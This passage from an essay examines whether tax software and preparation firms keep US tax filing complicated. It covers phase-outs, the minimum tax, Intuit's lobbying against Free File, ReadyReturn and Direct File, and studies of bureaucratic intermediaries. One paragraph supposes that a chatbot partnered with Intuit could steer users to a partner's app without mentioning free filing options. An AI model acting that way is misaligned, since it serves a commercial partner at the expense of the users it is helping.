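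After finishing a 59-page return in 2012, Howard Gleckman, also at the Tax Policy Center, jokingly proposed banning tax software and paid preparers for a year. He expected tax simplification to become wildly popular. Testing whether software made the tax code more complicated would require an experiment like this. Software spread across the whole country under a single federal tax code, so there is no comparison group in which people kept filing by hand and Congress was still constrained by what they could manage.

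Zelenak concedes that a direct causal connection would probably be impossible to prove, and relies on the timing and on the simplicity of the explanation. The timing supports him less than it first appears to. The earned income credit's phase-out dates from 1975, before the earliest tax software. Congress passed the 1986 phase-outs when computers produced about one return in eight. The two phase-outs that Zelenak considers cynical passed in 1990, when H&R Block was only testing software in a few places. After 1997, Congress added phase-outs more slowly, even though software was still spreading.

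The minimum tax also has an older cause. In 1981 Congress indexed parts of the ordinary income tax to inflation but not the minimum tax, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Alternative Minimum Tax for Individuals* (2016). As wages and prices rose, the fixed exemption protected fewer people. Newspapers had not yet begun to write about tax software in 1981, so Congress could not have been relying on taxpayers to own it.

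It is harder to explain why Congress let the problem go on for three decades. Software may have helped, but another reason was that by the 2000s a permanent fix would have cost so much revenue that Congress kept putting it off, as another post from the Tax Policy Center recounts. Lawmakers instead passed temporary patches that raised the exemption for a year or two at a time. Without the patch for 2011, 29 million people would have paid the tax instead of 4.3 million.

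Those patches show that software hadn't freed Congress from public opinion. Computers could have worked out the minimum tax for 29 million people as easily as for 4 million. But lawmakers presumably expected the other 25 million to be angry about the extra tax, even if it was easy to calculate. So if software weakened the constraint, it did so mainly where the burden was the effort of filing or costs that people didn't notice.

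Zelenak mentions in a footnote that some equally complicated provisions did not spread, such as the floor on medical deductions, which lets people deduct only expenses above 7.5% of their income. Floors need much the same arithmetic as phase-outs, so software should have made both easier to pass. According to Zelenak, floors did not spread because they can't be used to hide a tax increase or to limit a new benefit to people with modest incomes. If that is right, software at most let Congress do what it already wanted to do.

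Lawmakers often want complicated rules for reasons unrelated to software. *Radical Simplification of the Income Tax* (Gale 2024) argues that the fundamental cause of complexity is conflict among goals that most people share, such as fairness and economic efficiency. A flat payment for every child is simple, but it gives money to millionaires. A payment only for poor families needs a rule about who is poor, and it also needs a phase-out unless it stops abruptly at some income. Much of the complexity also exists to cut people's taxes, and taxpayers may not resent filling out a worksheet if it gets them a refund.

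The causation may also run the other way, with people buying software because their taxes had become so complicated. According to the *Introduction* (2004) to *The Crisis in Tax Administration*, Goolsbee's study for the book found that software users were mostly people comfortable with computers, and were not using it to escape complexity. That makes reverse causation less likely, at least for people who did their own taxes in those years.

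Goolsbee also found that people who didn't use software lost the most from complexity, much like the people without AI in the earlier worked example. By 2006, only 11% of returns were still done by hand, but that was about 15 million.

### What happened to the cost of filing?

The tax code could become more complicated while filing gets easier, if software improves faster than the law grows. *Rising Income Tax Complexity* (Benzarti and Wallossek, 2023) tried to track both the complexity of the law and the difficulty of filing by counting the words in the tax laws of six countries and surveying 796 American taxpayers.

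The US tax code grew about 40%, from 3.1 million words in 1994 to 4.3 million in 2021. But tax law grew by an even larger percentage in each of the other five countries (Canada, France, Germany, Morocco and Switzerland). This doesn't rule out software as a cause, because tax software was spreading outside the US too, and Benzarti and Wallossek didn't measure how many people used it in each country. But it suggests looking for causes that many countries share, such as governments' use of taxes to reward some activities and discourage others.

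Word count is a crude measure of complexity, as Benzarti and Wallossek acknowledge. A longer law can be clearer if the extra words settle a doubtful point. The German count jumped in 1995 largely because the government moved rules on child support into the income tax law. The US count covers the whole code, including parts that matter only to businesses. Word counts also barely reflect the arithmetic a law requires, because a phase-out affecting 20 million families may take up only a few lines.

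The July 2023 survey is closer to what people experience. Those who did their own taxes reported spending 4.4 hours on average, half of it using the software and half finding documents and learning about the law. Most respondents said taxes had become more complicated since they first filed, and those who had been filing longest reported the biggest change.

This is weaker evidence about software than it seems. The typical person in the survey first filed in 2006, when computers already produced 89% of returns, so few of them could compare using software with filing by hand. Nobody had asked a similar group the same questions in earlier decades. Benzarti and Wallossek recruited people online, and 85% did their own taxes, about twice the national share. They also found that the average taxpayer files more forms than before and that people search Google more often for help with taxes, but software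 can fill in an extra form almost instantly. The law got longer and people felt filing was getting harder, but it isn't clear whether they spend more hours on it than their parents did.

The survey is some evidence against the idea that help makes people content. After decades of software, 77% still found filing tedious and nearly everyone wanted a simpler system. About half were willing to pay for one, on average $130 a year. Saying so in a survey takes less effort than campaigning for simpler taxes, and Congress could ignore it. But software plainly hasn't stopped people from noticing that their taxes are complicated.

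The National Taxpayers Union (2013), a group that campaigns for lower and simpler taxes, found that the instruction booklet for the main individual tax form grew from 4 pages in 1945 to 17 in 1965, 52 in 1985, 142 in 2005 and 214 in 2012. The booklet tripled in length in the twenty years before 1985, when hardly anyone did their own taxes on a computer, and grew slightly less than threefold in the twenty years after. The number of pages added rose sharply, however, from 35 in the first period to 90 in the second. Neither comparison shows how long the booklet would have been in 2005 if people had still needed to read it.

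### Do voters keep taxes simple?

State income taxes allow a different kind of comparison, because the states have different politicians and voters. *The Etiology of Tax Complexity* (Slemrod, 2005) measured how complicated each state's income tax was by counting the lines on its forms and the pages in its instruction booklets. States with more professional legislatures, as measured by lawmakers' salaries, tended to have more complicated taxes, as did states with less active voters.

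The finding about voters fits Zelenak's argument. If politicians keep taxes simple because they fear complaints, they should have more freedom to complicate them where fewer people vote. The finding about salaries suggests a cause unrelated to taxpayers. Better-paid legislators may be able to spend more of the year making law, and may produce more of it.

But this correlation can't show that low turnout causes complicated taxes. Something else, such as a state's size or mix of industries, could affect both, or people might lose interest in politics partly because they can't understand what the government does. Slemrod's result supports the part of the theory that says public pressure matters, but it doesn't test whether software reduces that pressure. Testing that would require finding states where people adopted tax software at different times and checking whether the tax forms grew longer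 soon afterward.

### When Congress simplified anyway

The alternative minimum tax didn't keep growing after nearly everyone had tax software, which suggests that software hadn't removed every reason to keep taxes simple. Congress finally tied the tax to inflation in the American Taxpayer Relief Act of 2012, at an estimated cost of $1.8 trillion over ten years. This spared more than 30 million people who would otherwise have owed the tax for 2012. It didn't reduce the number already paying, because temporary patches had been holding that number down. The IRS counted 4.2 million payers in 2012, 3.9 million in 2013 and 4.6 million in 2016.

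The taxpayer watchdog's *Repeal the Alternative Minimum Tax* criticized the 2012 law for doing nothing about the tax's flaws. It said people still owed the tax mainly because they had children and paid state taxes.

The big drop in the number of people paying the minimum tax came with the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017. The Tax Policy Center's *How did the TCJA change the AMT?* estimates that the number fell from more than 5 million in 2017 to 200,000 in 2018. The law raised both the amount of income exempt from the tax and the income level at which that exemption began to shrink. For married couples, that threshold rose from $160,900 in 2017 to more than $1 million by 2020.

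The law also suspended personal exemptions and limited the deduction for state and local taxes to $10,000 under the ordinary rules. These had been the two main tax breaks that the minimum tax took away. Many families still lost part of their deduction, but now because of a fixed limit they could look up in advance instead of a second calculation hidden inside tax software. This partly answered Zelenak's complaint about the black box, though not everyone in high-tax states liked the change.

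The 2017 law made filing simpler in another way. Taxpayers can itemize, which means listing deductions such as mortgage interest and gifts to charity, or they can subtract a flat amount called the standard deduction. The law nearly doubled the standard deduction, so fewer people gained anything by itemizing. In 2017, 30.6% of returns had itemized deductions, according to USAFacts' *Trends in Itemized Deductions Since TCJA*. The share was 11.4% in 2018, according to the IRS's *Summary of Collections Before Refunds by Type of Return, FY 2019*, and had fallen to 9.5% by 2022.

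That saved people work that software had never done well. Someone who takes the standard deduction doesn't need to keep receipts from charities or work out which medical bills count. So the fall in itemizing is compatible with Zelenak's theory, under which Congress would still feel pressure over the chores that computers leave to people. The fall in the minimum tax is harder to explain under that theory, because software had already made the arithmetic easy.

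In *Tax Complexity 2018*, Brady (2018) expected the law to make filing easier for many people but warned that it had also created some new difficulties. The law added a deduction for certain business income. Early figures from the Tax Foundation, a research group that favors simpler taxes, showed that most of the benefit went to people with high incomes, who are also the most likely to have an accountant.

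Between 2001 and 2018, the number of people paying the minimum tax nearly quadrupled, leveled off and then fell by about 96%. Throughout that period, people used computers to prepare at least 80% of returns, and that share changed too little to explain both the rise and the fall. Software might have made the rise politically easier, but the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 caused it, and Congress reversed it once it was willing to give up the revenue.

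### The 2025 tax law

In 2025 Congress passed another large tax law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It kept the larger standard deduction and the higher minimum tax exemption, which were due to expire at the end of the year, but it also added complications. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tax Filing as Easy as Mobile Banking* puts the law at 331 pages, with large parts devoted to "new, intricate tax changes".

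The temporary deductions for tips, overtime pay, interest on some car loans, and people aged 65 or over all shrink as income rises, from different starting points and at different speeds. The deduction for older people is worth up to $6,000 and, for a single person, falls by six cents for every dollar of income above $75,000. Someone in the 22% bracket who earns another $1,000 in that range loses $60 of the deduction, which adds $13.20 to their tax. They keep $766.80 of the extra money instead of $780. Very few people will ever do this calculation themselves, and those who use tax software don't need to.

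This looks like what Zelenak predicted, but the design of the deductions doesn't show that lawmakers were relying on software. Phase-outs limit the cost of a tax break and keep it from the rich, and those reasons were enough for Congress in 1975. Software also can't do all of the new work alone. In general, only the extra part of overtime pay is deductible, such as the "half" in time-and-a-half, so a worker whose pay stub shows a single overtime figure has to calculate the extra part before entering it. The evidence for Zelenak's theory would be stronger if lawmakers had added only burdens that computers remove, but they also added some that computers don't.

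## Do companies that sell help with taxes keep filing difficult?

If Zelenak is right, tax software made complicated rules easier for Congress to pass. The companies that sell it may also have kept taxes difficult more deliberately, by lobbying. The two largest, H&R Block and Intuit, which makes TurboTax, accounted for 81% of the individual returns filed with tax software in 2019, according to ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom. Intuit has fought for more than twenty years, often with H&R Block, to stop the government from giving people a free way to file without Intuit.

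The government could do that by building its own software to ask people questions and fill in the forms, much as TurboTax does. It could also send taxpayers pre-filled returns to check, completed from data the tax authority already has, such as the wages employers report. President Reagan proposed freeing people from filing as part of a tax reform in 1985, and dozens of countries now put data on people's returns for them, according to Brookings, a Washington research group.

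### The Free File agreement

In 2001 the Bush administration planned to have the IRS build free filing software. Eight House Republicans objected that private companies already sold such software and that the government had no good reason to compete (Moynihan, 2022, *Digital Government, Public-Private Partnerships, and Administrative Burdens*). The congressman who represented TurboTax's hometown led the group.

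The IRS had its own doubts, because its commissioner, Charles Rossotti, didn't believe Congress would ever pay for enough staff to answer millions of people's questions about the software.

In October 2002 the IRS signed an agreement with a group of companies that Intuit had organized. The companies would offer free federal filing to at least 60% of taxpayers through the Free File program, and the IRS would not compete with them. Each company had to cover only 10% of taxpayers and could choose them by age, income or state. One year, TurboTax's offer was open to people who qualified for the earned income credit, people aged 22 or younger or 62 or older, and members of the military with a wage statement.

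TaxAct, a smaller company, saw an advantage in being easier to understand, and in 2004 it let everyone file free. Intuit and H&R Block matched the offer, and in 2005 more than 5 million people used the program. TaxAct's president later testified that Intuit had asked the other companies to restrict their offers. The Justice Department told the IRS that an agreement among the companies to do so would probably be illegal price fixing, but that the IRS could restrict the offers itself.

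The IRS did so later that year, and barred the companies from offering free filing through the program to anyone with an income above $50,000. An IRS official explained in a letter that if the growth had continued, many software companies might have gone out of business. Use of Free File eventually fell to about half its 2005 level.

### California fills in the return

In 2005 California tested pre-filled state income tax returns in a pilot called ReadyReturn. The state completed each form using wages reported by employers and household details from the previous year's return, then sent it to the taxpayer. Joe Bankman, a Stanford law professor who helped design the system, explained in an interview reproduced by Stanford Law School that if the form was correct, people only had to submit it.

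About 11,000 of the 50,000 people invited took part in the pilot, and they saved around $30 and half an hour on average, according to Priceonomics. The Los Angeles Times' *Maker of Tax Software Opposes State Filing Help* reports that more than 96% said they would do it again. The participants were volunteers with simple returns, so the pilot couldn't show how well pre-filling would work for someone with a business or several sources of income.

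Intuit spent more than $1 million lobbying California lawmakers as ReadyReturn was starting. Republican legislators argued that a return the state had filled in might miss deductions. That is a fair concern, since an employer's wage report doesn't show what a worker gave to charity. The Republicans held up the entire state budget more than once to demand an end to ReadyReturn, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California tried to save the nation from the misery of tax filing* (2021). In 2006 the legislature cut off the program's funding, which made it hard to expand.

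Intuit also helped pay for a campaign to persuade nonprofits serving poor people that ReadyReturn wasted public money. Dennis Ventry, a tax law professor, called the campaign's claims about the program's cost and users "simply untrue." Supporters of a similar system in Maryland gave up when California's stalled, and Virginia abandoned its filing software at the industry's request.

### Hiding the free option

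In 2019 ProPublica published an investigation based on Intuit's internal documents and interviews with former employees. Intuit called government plans to make filing easier "encroachment." A 2007 presentation to its board described a decade of proposals for IRS software or a system without returns, and added, "All were stopped." Another document set out a plan to get Congress to ban the IRS from spending money on such a system. Within a few years, Congress had passed a spending law that barred the IRS from sending anyone "a proposed final return."

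Intuit added code to its TurboTax Free File page that hid it from search engines such as Google, and H&R Block did the same with its own page. Intuit advertised a separate product, TurboTax Free Edition, which was free only for some returns. People who needed certain common forms had to upgrade, and they often found this out after entering most of their information. Anyone who started with the paid Deluxe version never saw an offer to switch to the free one, even if it would have produced the same return.

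TurboTax also made filing look harder than it was. One animation showed the program scanning a return line by line, but it didn't correspond to any real calculation. Former employees told ProPublica that designers added the delay to play on users' worries and then calm them. Intuit said it used such animations to give customers peace of mind.

In an audit, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that 14.1 million people who qualified for Free File had paid to file in 2019. About 9 million of them didn't know about the program or how to reach it. Moynihan estimates that the industry made about $1 billion in profit from these customers. Intuit said it had been clear and fair with its customers, and that millions of people filed free with TurboTax outside the government program.

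In 2019 the IRS dropped its promise not to compete and told the companies to stop hiding their free pages. H&R Block left Free File the next year and Intuit left in 2021. In 2022 Intuit agreed to pay $141 million to settle claims by all 50 states and the District of Columbia that it had misled people with advertisements for free filing. It admitted no wrongdoing. The American Prospect reports that Pennsylvania's attorney general later called Intuit's practices "deceptive" and "illegal". The settlement was less than a tenth of what ProPublica estimated TurboTax earned in one year from customers who could have filed free.

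### Direct File

Intuit's departure from Free File helped persuade officials to build a public alternative, according to the Economic Security Project's *The story of Direct File and tax access reform*. In 2022 Congress gave the IRS $15 million to study the idea, and in 2024 the IRS launched Direct File, a free online service that guided people through their federal return. It worked only for fairly simple returns in certain states, and excluded people who were self-employed or wanted to itemize deductions.

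The Treasury Department's *Report on the Replacement of Direct File* (2025) gives the results for its two seasons:

| | Tax year 2023 | Tax year 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| States taking part | 12 | 25 |
| Eligible taxpayers or households (estimate) | 19 million | 32 million |
| Accepted returns | 140,803 | 296,531 |
| Reported cost, at least | $31.8 million | $41 million |
| Cost per accepted return | $226 | $138 |

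By then the Trump administration was in office, and the Treasury used these numbers to justify closing the program. Fewer than 1% of the people who could use Direct File did, and each return cost far more than the $9 to $16 the IRS had forecast. The reported costs also left out lawyers, call centers and other support. Free File cost the government very little, and people filed 2.7 million returns through it.

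But the IRS's forecast assumed at least 5 million users. Most of the cost of software is in building it rather than in serving each additional person, so a small program will always look expensive per return. In the second season, the number of returns more than doubled while the reported cost rose by less than a third. Free File is also a weak example of a popular program. After more than twenty years, it attracted 2.8% of the 98 million taxpayers or households that qualified.

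Some of the low use had little to do with the software. News outlets reported in February 2025 that the government had eliminated Direct File, though it was still running, according to TIGTA's *Direct File Activity for the 2025 Filing Season* (2026), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general. Managers blamed this confusion and a lack of outreach. In mid-March, a month before the season ended, they were ordered to stop developing Direct File. The auditors counted $16.2 million in costs for the fiscal year up to May 2025, but the Treasury's $41 million covers a different period.

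Supporters of Direct File cite a survey from its first season, in which about 91% of users rated it excellent or above average and 86% said it had increased their trust in the IRS. The Treasury Department points out that the survey covered only people who had submitted a return. Around 230,000 others started one and didn't finish. In the second season, 59% of the 751,000 people who registered never filed through Direct File. Some were ineligible or ran into technical problems, but the IRS didn't survey the people who never filed to find out how many simply disliked it.

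The Treasury Department concludes from other surveys that people have little interest in a government tool. In one of them, from 2023, 48% of respondents with a simple return preferred their current software if it were free, and 15% chose Direct File. But another 37% wanted the IRS to fill in the return for them, so just over half preferred one of the two government options. In a version without a state return, 62% chose their current software. If the survey is a guide, Direct File may have struggled because people still had to fill in their own returns.

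Brookings puts the average burden of a tax return at 13 hours and $290, which makes $138 of public money seem less extravagant. But that average includes complicated returns that Direct File couldn't handle, so its users probably saved less. ITEP, a research group that supported the program, notes that Intuit received $492 million in federal research tax credits over five years. That figure gives a sense of scale for the program's budget but doesn't show that Direct File was worth the money, since other companies can claim the same credits.

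The Treasury Department announced in October 2025 that it was suspending Direct File, and nobody could use it to file in 2026. The program was expensive at the size it reached in its two seasons, but the seasons were too short, and there was too much confusion during the second, to judge how large it could have become.

### Counting the lobbying money

Published totals for the industry's lobbying spending vary widely because they cover different years and count different things. Critics often repeat $39 million, which comes from an Associated Press analysis of lobbying disclosures, published by Fortune (2023). The analysis found that companies and campaign groups had reported spending $39.3 million since 2006, including $25.6 million by Intuit, about $9.6 million by H&R Block and roughly $3 million by Americans for Tax Reform, an anti-tax group.

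The total includes some groups that supported free electronic filing. It also includes money spent on other subjects, because federal law doesn't require lobbyists to report how much they spend on each issue. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office omits both qualifications and attributes more than $39 million to members of two industry groups. The letter also gives a larger figure, $44.8 million, for Intuit alone, but it goes back to 1998.

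Warren has also said that Intuit spent nearly $4 million in both 2023 and 2024 trying to kill Direct File, but that figure covers all of the company's lobbying. Bloomberg Government's *Tax Prep, GOP-Aligned Groups Lobby to End IRS' Direct File* (2025) instead reports that Intuit spent about $3 million lobbying on all issues in the first nine months of 2025.

The highest figure comes from Congressman Mark Pocan, who in April 2026 put the combined lobbying bill of Intuit and H&R Block for the previous ten years at over $85 million, according to Legis1's *Intuit Ramps Up Lobbying Spend in First Quarter Amid Tax Law Implementation*. That looks too high, because the two companies together spent about $5 million in 2016, by ProPublica's count, and about $6 million in 2022, according to Warren's office. At that rate, reaching $85 million would take well over a decade.

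Campaign donations are counted separately. NOTUS, a Washington news site, reports that 27 of 29 Republicans who signed a letter against Direct File had received a total of $1.8 million over their careers from people and groups connected with the industry. It is impossible to tell from these totals exactly how much the companies spent to block easier filing, but Intuit's internal documents show that blocking it was a central aim of the company's lobbying.

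### Did they also lobby for complicated tax law?

Critics often accuse tax companies both of fighting government software and of lobbying to make the law itself more complicated. These are separate charges, because a company could fight the software without caring how many phase-outs Congress writes.

Intuit had a motive to keep the tax code complex. Forman, the official behind the 2001 software plan, said the industry "lives off the complexity of the tax code." Under TurboTax's pricing, an extra form could turn a free customer into a paying one. But this motive doesn't show that Intuit lobbied for complexity, and none of the internal documents that ProPublica quotes contains a proposal to add rules to the tax code.

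Lobbying disclosures don't settle whether tax-preparation companies keep filing difficult. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Intuit, Inc. and Affiliates (formerly Intuit, Inc.)* lists bills that the company named in its disclosures, many of which concern Free File or refund fraud. The list also includes the bill that became the 2017 tax law, which made filing simpler for millions of people, but naming a bill doesn't show which parts of it a company supported. A letter from Intuit opposing the larger standard deduction would be much stronger evidence that the company tried to keep filing difficult.

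Intuit says it supports simpler tax filing, though not a system in which the government prepares returns. Bill Harris, a former Intuit chief executive, went further when he told Fortune (2024) that US taxes were "so, so complex", called for a "radical reformation" of the law and said he hoped Direct File would succeed. He no longer ran the company, so his views are weak evidence of its policy, but they show that someone can make money from tax software and still want simpler taxes.

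The companies may have helped keep tax law complicated without asking Congress to do so. Scholars who support pre-filled returns told the Los Angeles Times that Congress would have to adjust the tax code to make them work well, because US taxes are more complicated than those in countries that already pre-fill returns. If Congress had committed to pre-filling, it would have had a new reason to remove rules that depend on facts the IRS doesn't know. When Intuit blocked pre-filling, it also removed that reason. Even with pre-filling, Congress might have kept those rules and left the people they apply to filing the old way.

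### Campaigners who want taxes to be felt

Some of Intuit's allies opposed government filing for their own reasons. Americans for Tax Reform and its leader, Grover Norquist, campaigned against ReadyReturn and later federal proposals. Norquist and other conservatives warned that the government would use a bigger role in filing to trap taxpayers and get more money out of them.

Some opponents of high taxes also think that paying should be unpleasant. They argue that if the government takes money quietly, people won't notice how much they pay and won't vote to keep it down. As governor of California, Reagan resisted having employers deduct state income tax from pay because he thought taxes should hurt, though as president he proposed letting people skip filing a return. Will Marshall, the head of a pro-business think tank, made a milder version of the argument, calling tax filing "a teachable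 moment" that makes people review their finances.

This argument is about salience, or how noticeable a cost is to the person who bears it. Like Zelenak's worry about the black box, it rests on the view that voters should know what the government takes from them. But people can feel a tax without understanding it. Millions of families found the alternative minimum tax painful and had no idea why they owed it.

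Tax software is also an odd way to make people notice how much tax they pay. Most employees have already paid through their wages by the time they file, and TurboTax shows them a running total of the refund they can expect. A taxpayer who has paid $9,000 over the year may mostly feel pleased about getting $2,000 back. If making people notice their taxes were the only goal, a short statement of the year's total tax would work better than having them spend an evening entering data.

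### Would a public helper hide the rules too?

Direct File and pre-filled returns don't make the law simpler, a weakness their supporters rarely dwell on. A worker using Direct File faced the same phase-outs as one using TurboTax and had no more need to understand them. ReadyReturn required even less of people, who could accept a finished return without seeing the calculations. If private software protects Congress from complaints about complexity, free government software could do so even better, because people also wouldn't have a tax company's bill to complain about.

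Intuit made a related objection in a statement opposing a government system, arguing that people don't want "the tax collector, assessor, auditor, and enforcer" to prepare their taxes too. This argument is partly self-serving, but the government does have a conflict of interest. If the authority that sends the bill also supplies the only explanation of it, people may struggle to spot a mistake in the authority's favor. A tax company has a different conflict of interest, since it gains from selling an upgrade whether or not the customer needs it.

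The Los Angeles Times names Germany among the countries with pre-filled returns, yet German tax law has grown faster than the US code, by Benzarti and Wallossek's word counts. This doesn't mean pre-filling caused the growth, since Germany began offering it only in 2014, late in the period they measured. But Germany's case suggests that a country can make filing easier without shortening its tax laws.

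One advantage of a public filing service over a private one is that awkward rules make work for the government itself. The Direct File audit gives some small examples. The IRS wanted to import more of people's financial information automatically, but employers and banks often don't have to send it until after most people have started filing. The auditors noted that Congress would need to change those deadlines. Privacy law also stopped Direct File from importing a spouse's wage data when a couple filed together. TurboTax's customers ran into similar gaps, but they typed in the missing data themselves, so officials had no need to notice.

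Those are rules about who reports what and when, which are easier to change than rules about who owes tax. The pressure would also fall on the IRS, but Congress writes the law. Moynihan points out that the IRS lost 35% of its staff between 1992 and 2020 while the US population grew by 28%. Congress was willing to let that happen, so it might well leave the IRS to struggle with complicated returns too.

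### Do AI companies have the same interest?

In October 2026 Intuit relaunched Credit Karma Tax, which lets anyone file a federal return for free, however complicated the return is. A state return costs $15. *Intuit launches Credit Karma Tax with free federal filing* (Bacudo, 2026) describes optional extras, including a review by a tax expert for $39 and loans of up to $4,000 for people waiting for a refund. According to Credit Karma's own page, Intuit can afford the offer because other customers pay for its premium products.

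This changes what Intuit gains from a complicated tax code, at least for these customers, because a new form no longer makes them upgrade. But Intuit still benefits when people come to it at tax time, because it can offer them loans, bank accounts and advice on spending their refund. A pre-filled return from the government would take away that opportunity even if the tax code became much simpler. So Intuit could have less reason to want difficult forms and still have good reason to oppose public filing.

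The offer resembles one that Intuit made in 1999, when it gave free software to the poorest taxpayers partly to discourage the government from building its own. In March 2026, 160 lawmakers had introduced a bill called the Direct File Act, so Intuit had a similar reason this time. It may also just want more customers, and the timing alone can't show which. The service may make taxes easier to understand, because Intuit plans to add an AI agent that explains the results on a person's return. The agent could tell Zelenak why a five-figure deduction barely changed the total.

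Some of the AI in Intuit's products comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In November 2025 the companies announced an agreement under which Intuit will pay OpenAI more than $100 million over several years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Intuit to Spend Over $100 Million on OpenAI Models in New Deal* (2025). OpenAI's models will help with tasks such as tax preparation, and people will be able to use Intuit's apps inside ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a partnership with Intuit in February 2026.

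An AI company has much less reason than Intuit to defend any particular piece of paperwork. California's ReadyReturn threatened a large part of Intuit's business, which made it worth fighting even in a single state. If California simplified a form, it would barely affect OpenAI, because someone who no longer needs help with taxes can still ask ChatGPT about a lease, a rash or a job application. AI companies may benefit from confusing paperwork in general, but that benefit is spread over thousands of rules, and lobbying to keep any one of them would rarely be worth the money. AI companies could also hurt the tax firms, if people start asking a chatbot for help they used to buy from TurboTax.

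Partnerships between AI companies and tax firms bring their interests closer together. OpenAI now has a large customer, Intuit, that would lose business if the government took over filing. That probably isn't enough to make OpenAI lobby against public filing, since Intuit's payments cover all its products, not just tax. The partnership could have more effect on what people see when they ask ChatGPT for help with taxes. OpenAI (2025) says Intuit's apps in ChatGPT will answer tax questions, estimate refunds, connect people with tax experts and help them find credit products.

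Millions of people paid to file their taxes in 2019 because they didn't know they could file for free. A chatbot could tell people like them about Free File, or about the volunteers who prepare returns at libraries and community centers. It could also send them to a partner's app first, and someone who found that app convenient might never ask what else was available.

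## What happened where other helpers or automatic payment took over?

People were paying others to deal with officials long before tax software existed. Brazilians call such a helper a *despachante*, and Mexicans have hired "coyotes" to get driver's licenses. *Dispatchers* (Fredriksson, 2008) reports that starting a company in Brazil took 18 steps at various government offices, and that almost all new firms hired a despachante instead of completing them themselves.

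These helpers sell knowledge and connections. A despachante knows how to fill in the forms and who should get the copies, and may also have friends in the office who move a client's file to the top of the pile. A third of the staff at Tanzania's revenue authority lost their jobs after an anti-corruption campaign, and many of them set up agencies that helped people deal with their former colleagues. A chatbot can supply much of the knowledge but not the connections.

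### When officials share what people save

*Bureaucracy intermediaries, corruption and red tape* (Fredriksson, 2014) presents an economic model of this trade. Earlier research had mostly treated intermediaries as a way to break the rules. In this model, intermediaries save people time, and the officials they deal with want a share of the value of that time.

Suppose getting a license takes ten hours of queuing and an applicant values their time at $10 an hour, so applying alone uses $100 worth of their time. An agent offers to handle it for $70 and gives $40 of that to an official for quick service. The applicant is $30 better off. In the model, too, people who use intermediaries gain as long as the procedure stays the same.

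But the official can make the procedure longer. If it takes twenty hours, doing it alone costs applicants $200 of their time, so the agent can charge $140 and pass on $80. The agent now saves applicants $60, more than before, but they pay $140 for a license that used to cost $100 in time without any help.

Officials who take bribes directly from the public may also want long queues. Fredriksson finds that they choose even longer procedures when intermediaries exist, and that people are then worse off than under direct bribery alone. An earlier version of the paper (Fredriksson 2010) calls them "unambiguously worse off." The model doesn't show that adding helpers to an honest office would make it slower.

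*Dispatchers* suggests why corrupt officials might prefer to deal with agents. An applicant may meet an official only once and has little to lose by reporting a demand for money. An agent comes back every week and profits from the arrangement, so neither side wants to expose it.

That paper also sets out the decision a firm faces, in a simpler, earlier version of the model. Let *A* be a firm's output, which ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across firms. A license multiplies output by *g*. Getting one takes *n* steps, and each step costs a fee of *p* and a fraction *t* of the firm's output in lost time. Going through the procedure alone pays off if the output with a license, minus the fees and lost time, is at least as high as the output without one:

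*gA* − *np* − *ntA* ≥ *A*

This means that only firms with an output of at least *np*/(*g* − 1 − *nt*) will apply.

Suppose a license doubles output, and *p* and *t* are both 0.05. With five steps, the cutoff is one-third, so two-thirds of firms get a license. With ten steps, the cutoff rises to 1, and no firm gains by applying alone. If an agent offers to complete all ten steps for 0.6, any firm with an output above 0.6 gains from paying, so 40% of firms can get a license. When a procedure is already terrible, helpers can therefore let in people it would have shut out.

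The same calculation limits how much red tape officials add. If they make a license too expensive, firms will operate without one and the officials will earn nothing from them. *Dispatchers* also finds that the incentive to add red tape depends on how officials and agents are organized, so it isn't always present.

The harmful result depends on officials taking part of what people save. If the agent in the example kept the whole $70, the official would gain nothing by doubling the queue. The model does not include public complaints. Its officials add steps because they profit from them, whereas in Zelenak's account members of Congress only had to stop worrying about taxpayers' anger.

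Fredriksson's summary of the model for the IGC, a research center on economic growth, cites some evidence from Brazil and India that intermediaries are common where licensing is complicated. That fits the model, but intermediaries would also be common there if people hired them because the procedures were already bad. Looking at how officials treat people who come without an agent helps distinguish the two explanations.

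### Failing the driving test in Delhi

*Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?* (Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues, 2006) followed 822 people who wanted a driver's license in New Delhi. Recruiters found them outside the city's transport offices in 2004 and approached only men, because every woman in a pilot study had dropped out.

The researchers randomly assigned the applicants to three groups. They offered one group a bonus of 2,000 rupees, about a third of a typical month's pay, for getting a license within 31 days of receiving a learner's permit, one day more than the legal minimum. They offered another group up to 15 free driving lessons right away. The comparison group got neither.

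People who got a license then took a surprise driving test from an independent school, whose examiners didn't know which group anyone belonged to. The test began with questions such as which pedal was the brake, and anyone who couldn't answer them failed without being allowed to drive.

| | Comparison | Bonus | Lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got a license | 39% | 65% | 48% |
| Used an agent (of those licensed) | 78% | 78% | 59% |
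| Failed the surprise test automatically (of those licensed) | 61% | 69% | 11% |

The bonus did much more than the lessons to help people get a license, although most people in the bonus group who got one couldn't safely start a car. The published version of the study, *Obtaining a Driver's License in India* (2007), reports that the lessons also improved people's chances.

Most people hired an agent to get their driving license. In the comparison group, 94% of those who got a license without an agent took the official driving test, but only 12% of those who used an agent did. A license officially cost 450 rupees, but people in the comparison group paid an average of 1,127. Only seven people in the whole study said they had bribed an official directly.

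Applicants paid agents for more than saving time. The service cost around 600 rupees, but Bertrand and colleagues estimate that it saved about two hours, worth some 80 rupees at the applicants' average wage.

The clearest sign that officials were creating hurdles is that they passed good and bad drivers at almost the same rate. Among people who started without an agent and took the official test, 65% in the comparison group, 67% in the bonus group and 68% in the lesson group passed the first time and didn't go on to hire an agent. Yet in the surprise test, 35% of these people in the comparison group failed automatically, as did 44% in the bonus group and only 12% in the lesson group.

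A person who failed the driving test could wait at least a week to retake it, or pay an agent and probably skip it. Bertrand and colleagues conclude that officials failed people arbitrarily to push them toward agents. They doubted that laziness was the reason, because the examiner was already in the car and could have told good drivers from bad ones with very little extra effort.

That conclusion is persuasive but indirect, because nobody saw agents pay officials. The pass rates also leave out people who hired an agent from the start, who may have differed from the rest. Dropout was a smaller problem. The researchers lost track of more people in the comparison and lesson groups than in the bonus group, but even on pessimistic assumptions the bonus group was the most likely to get a license.

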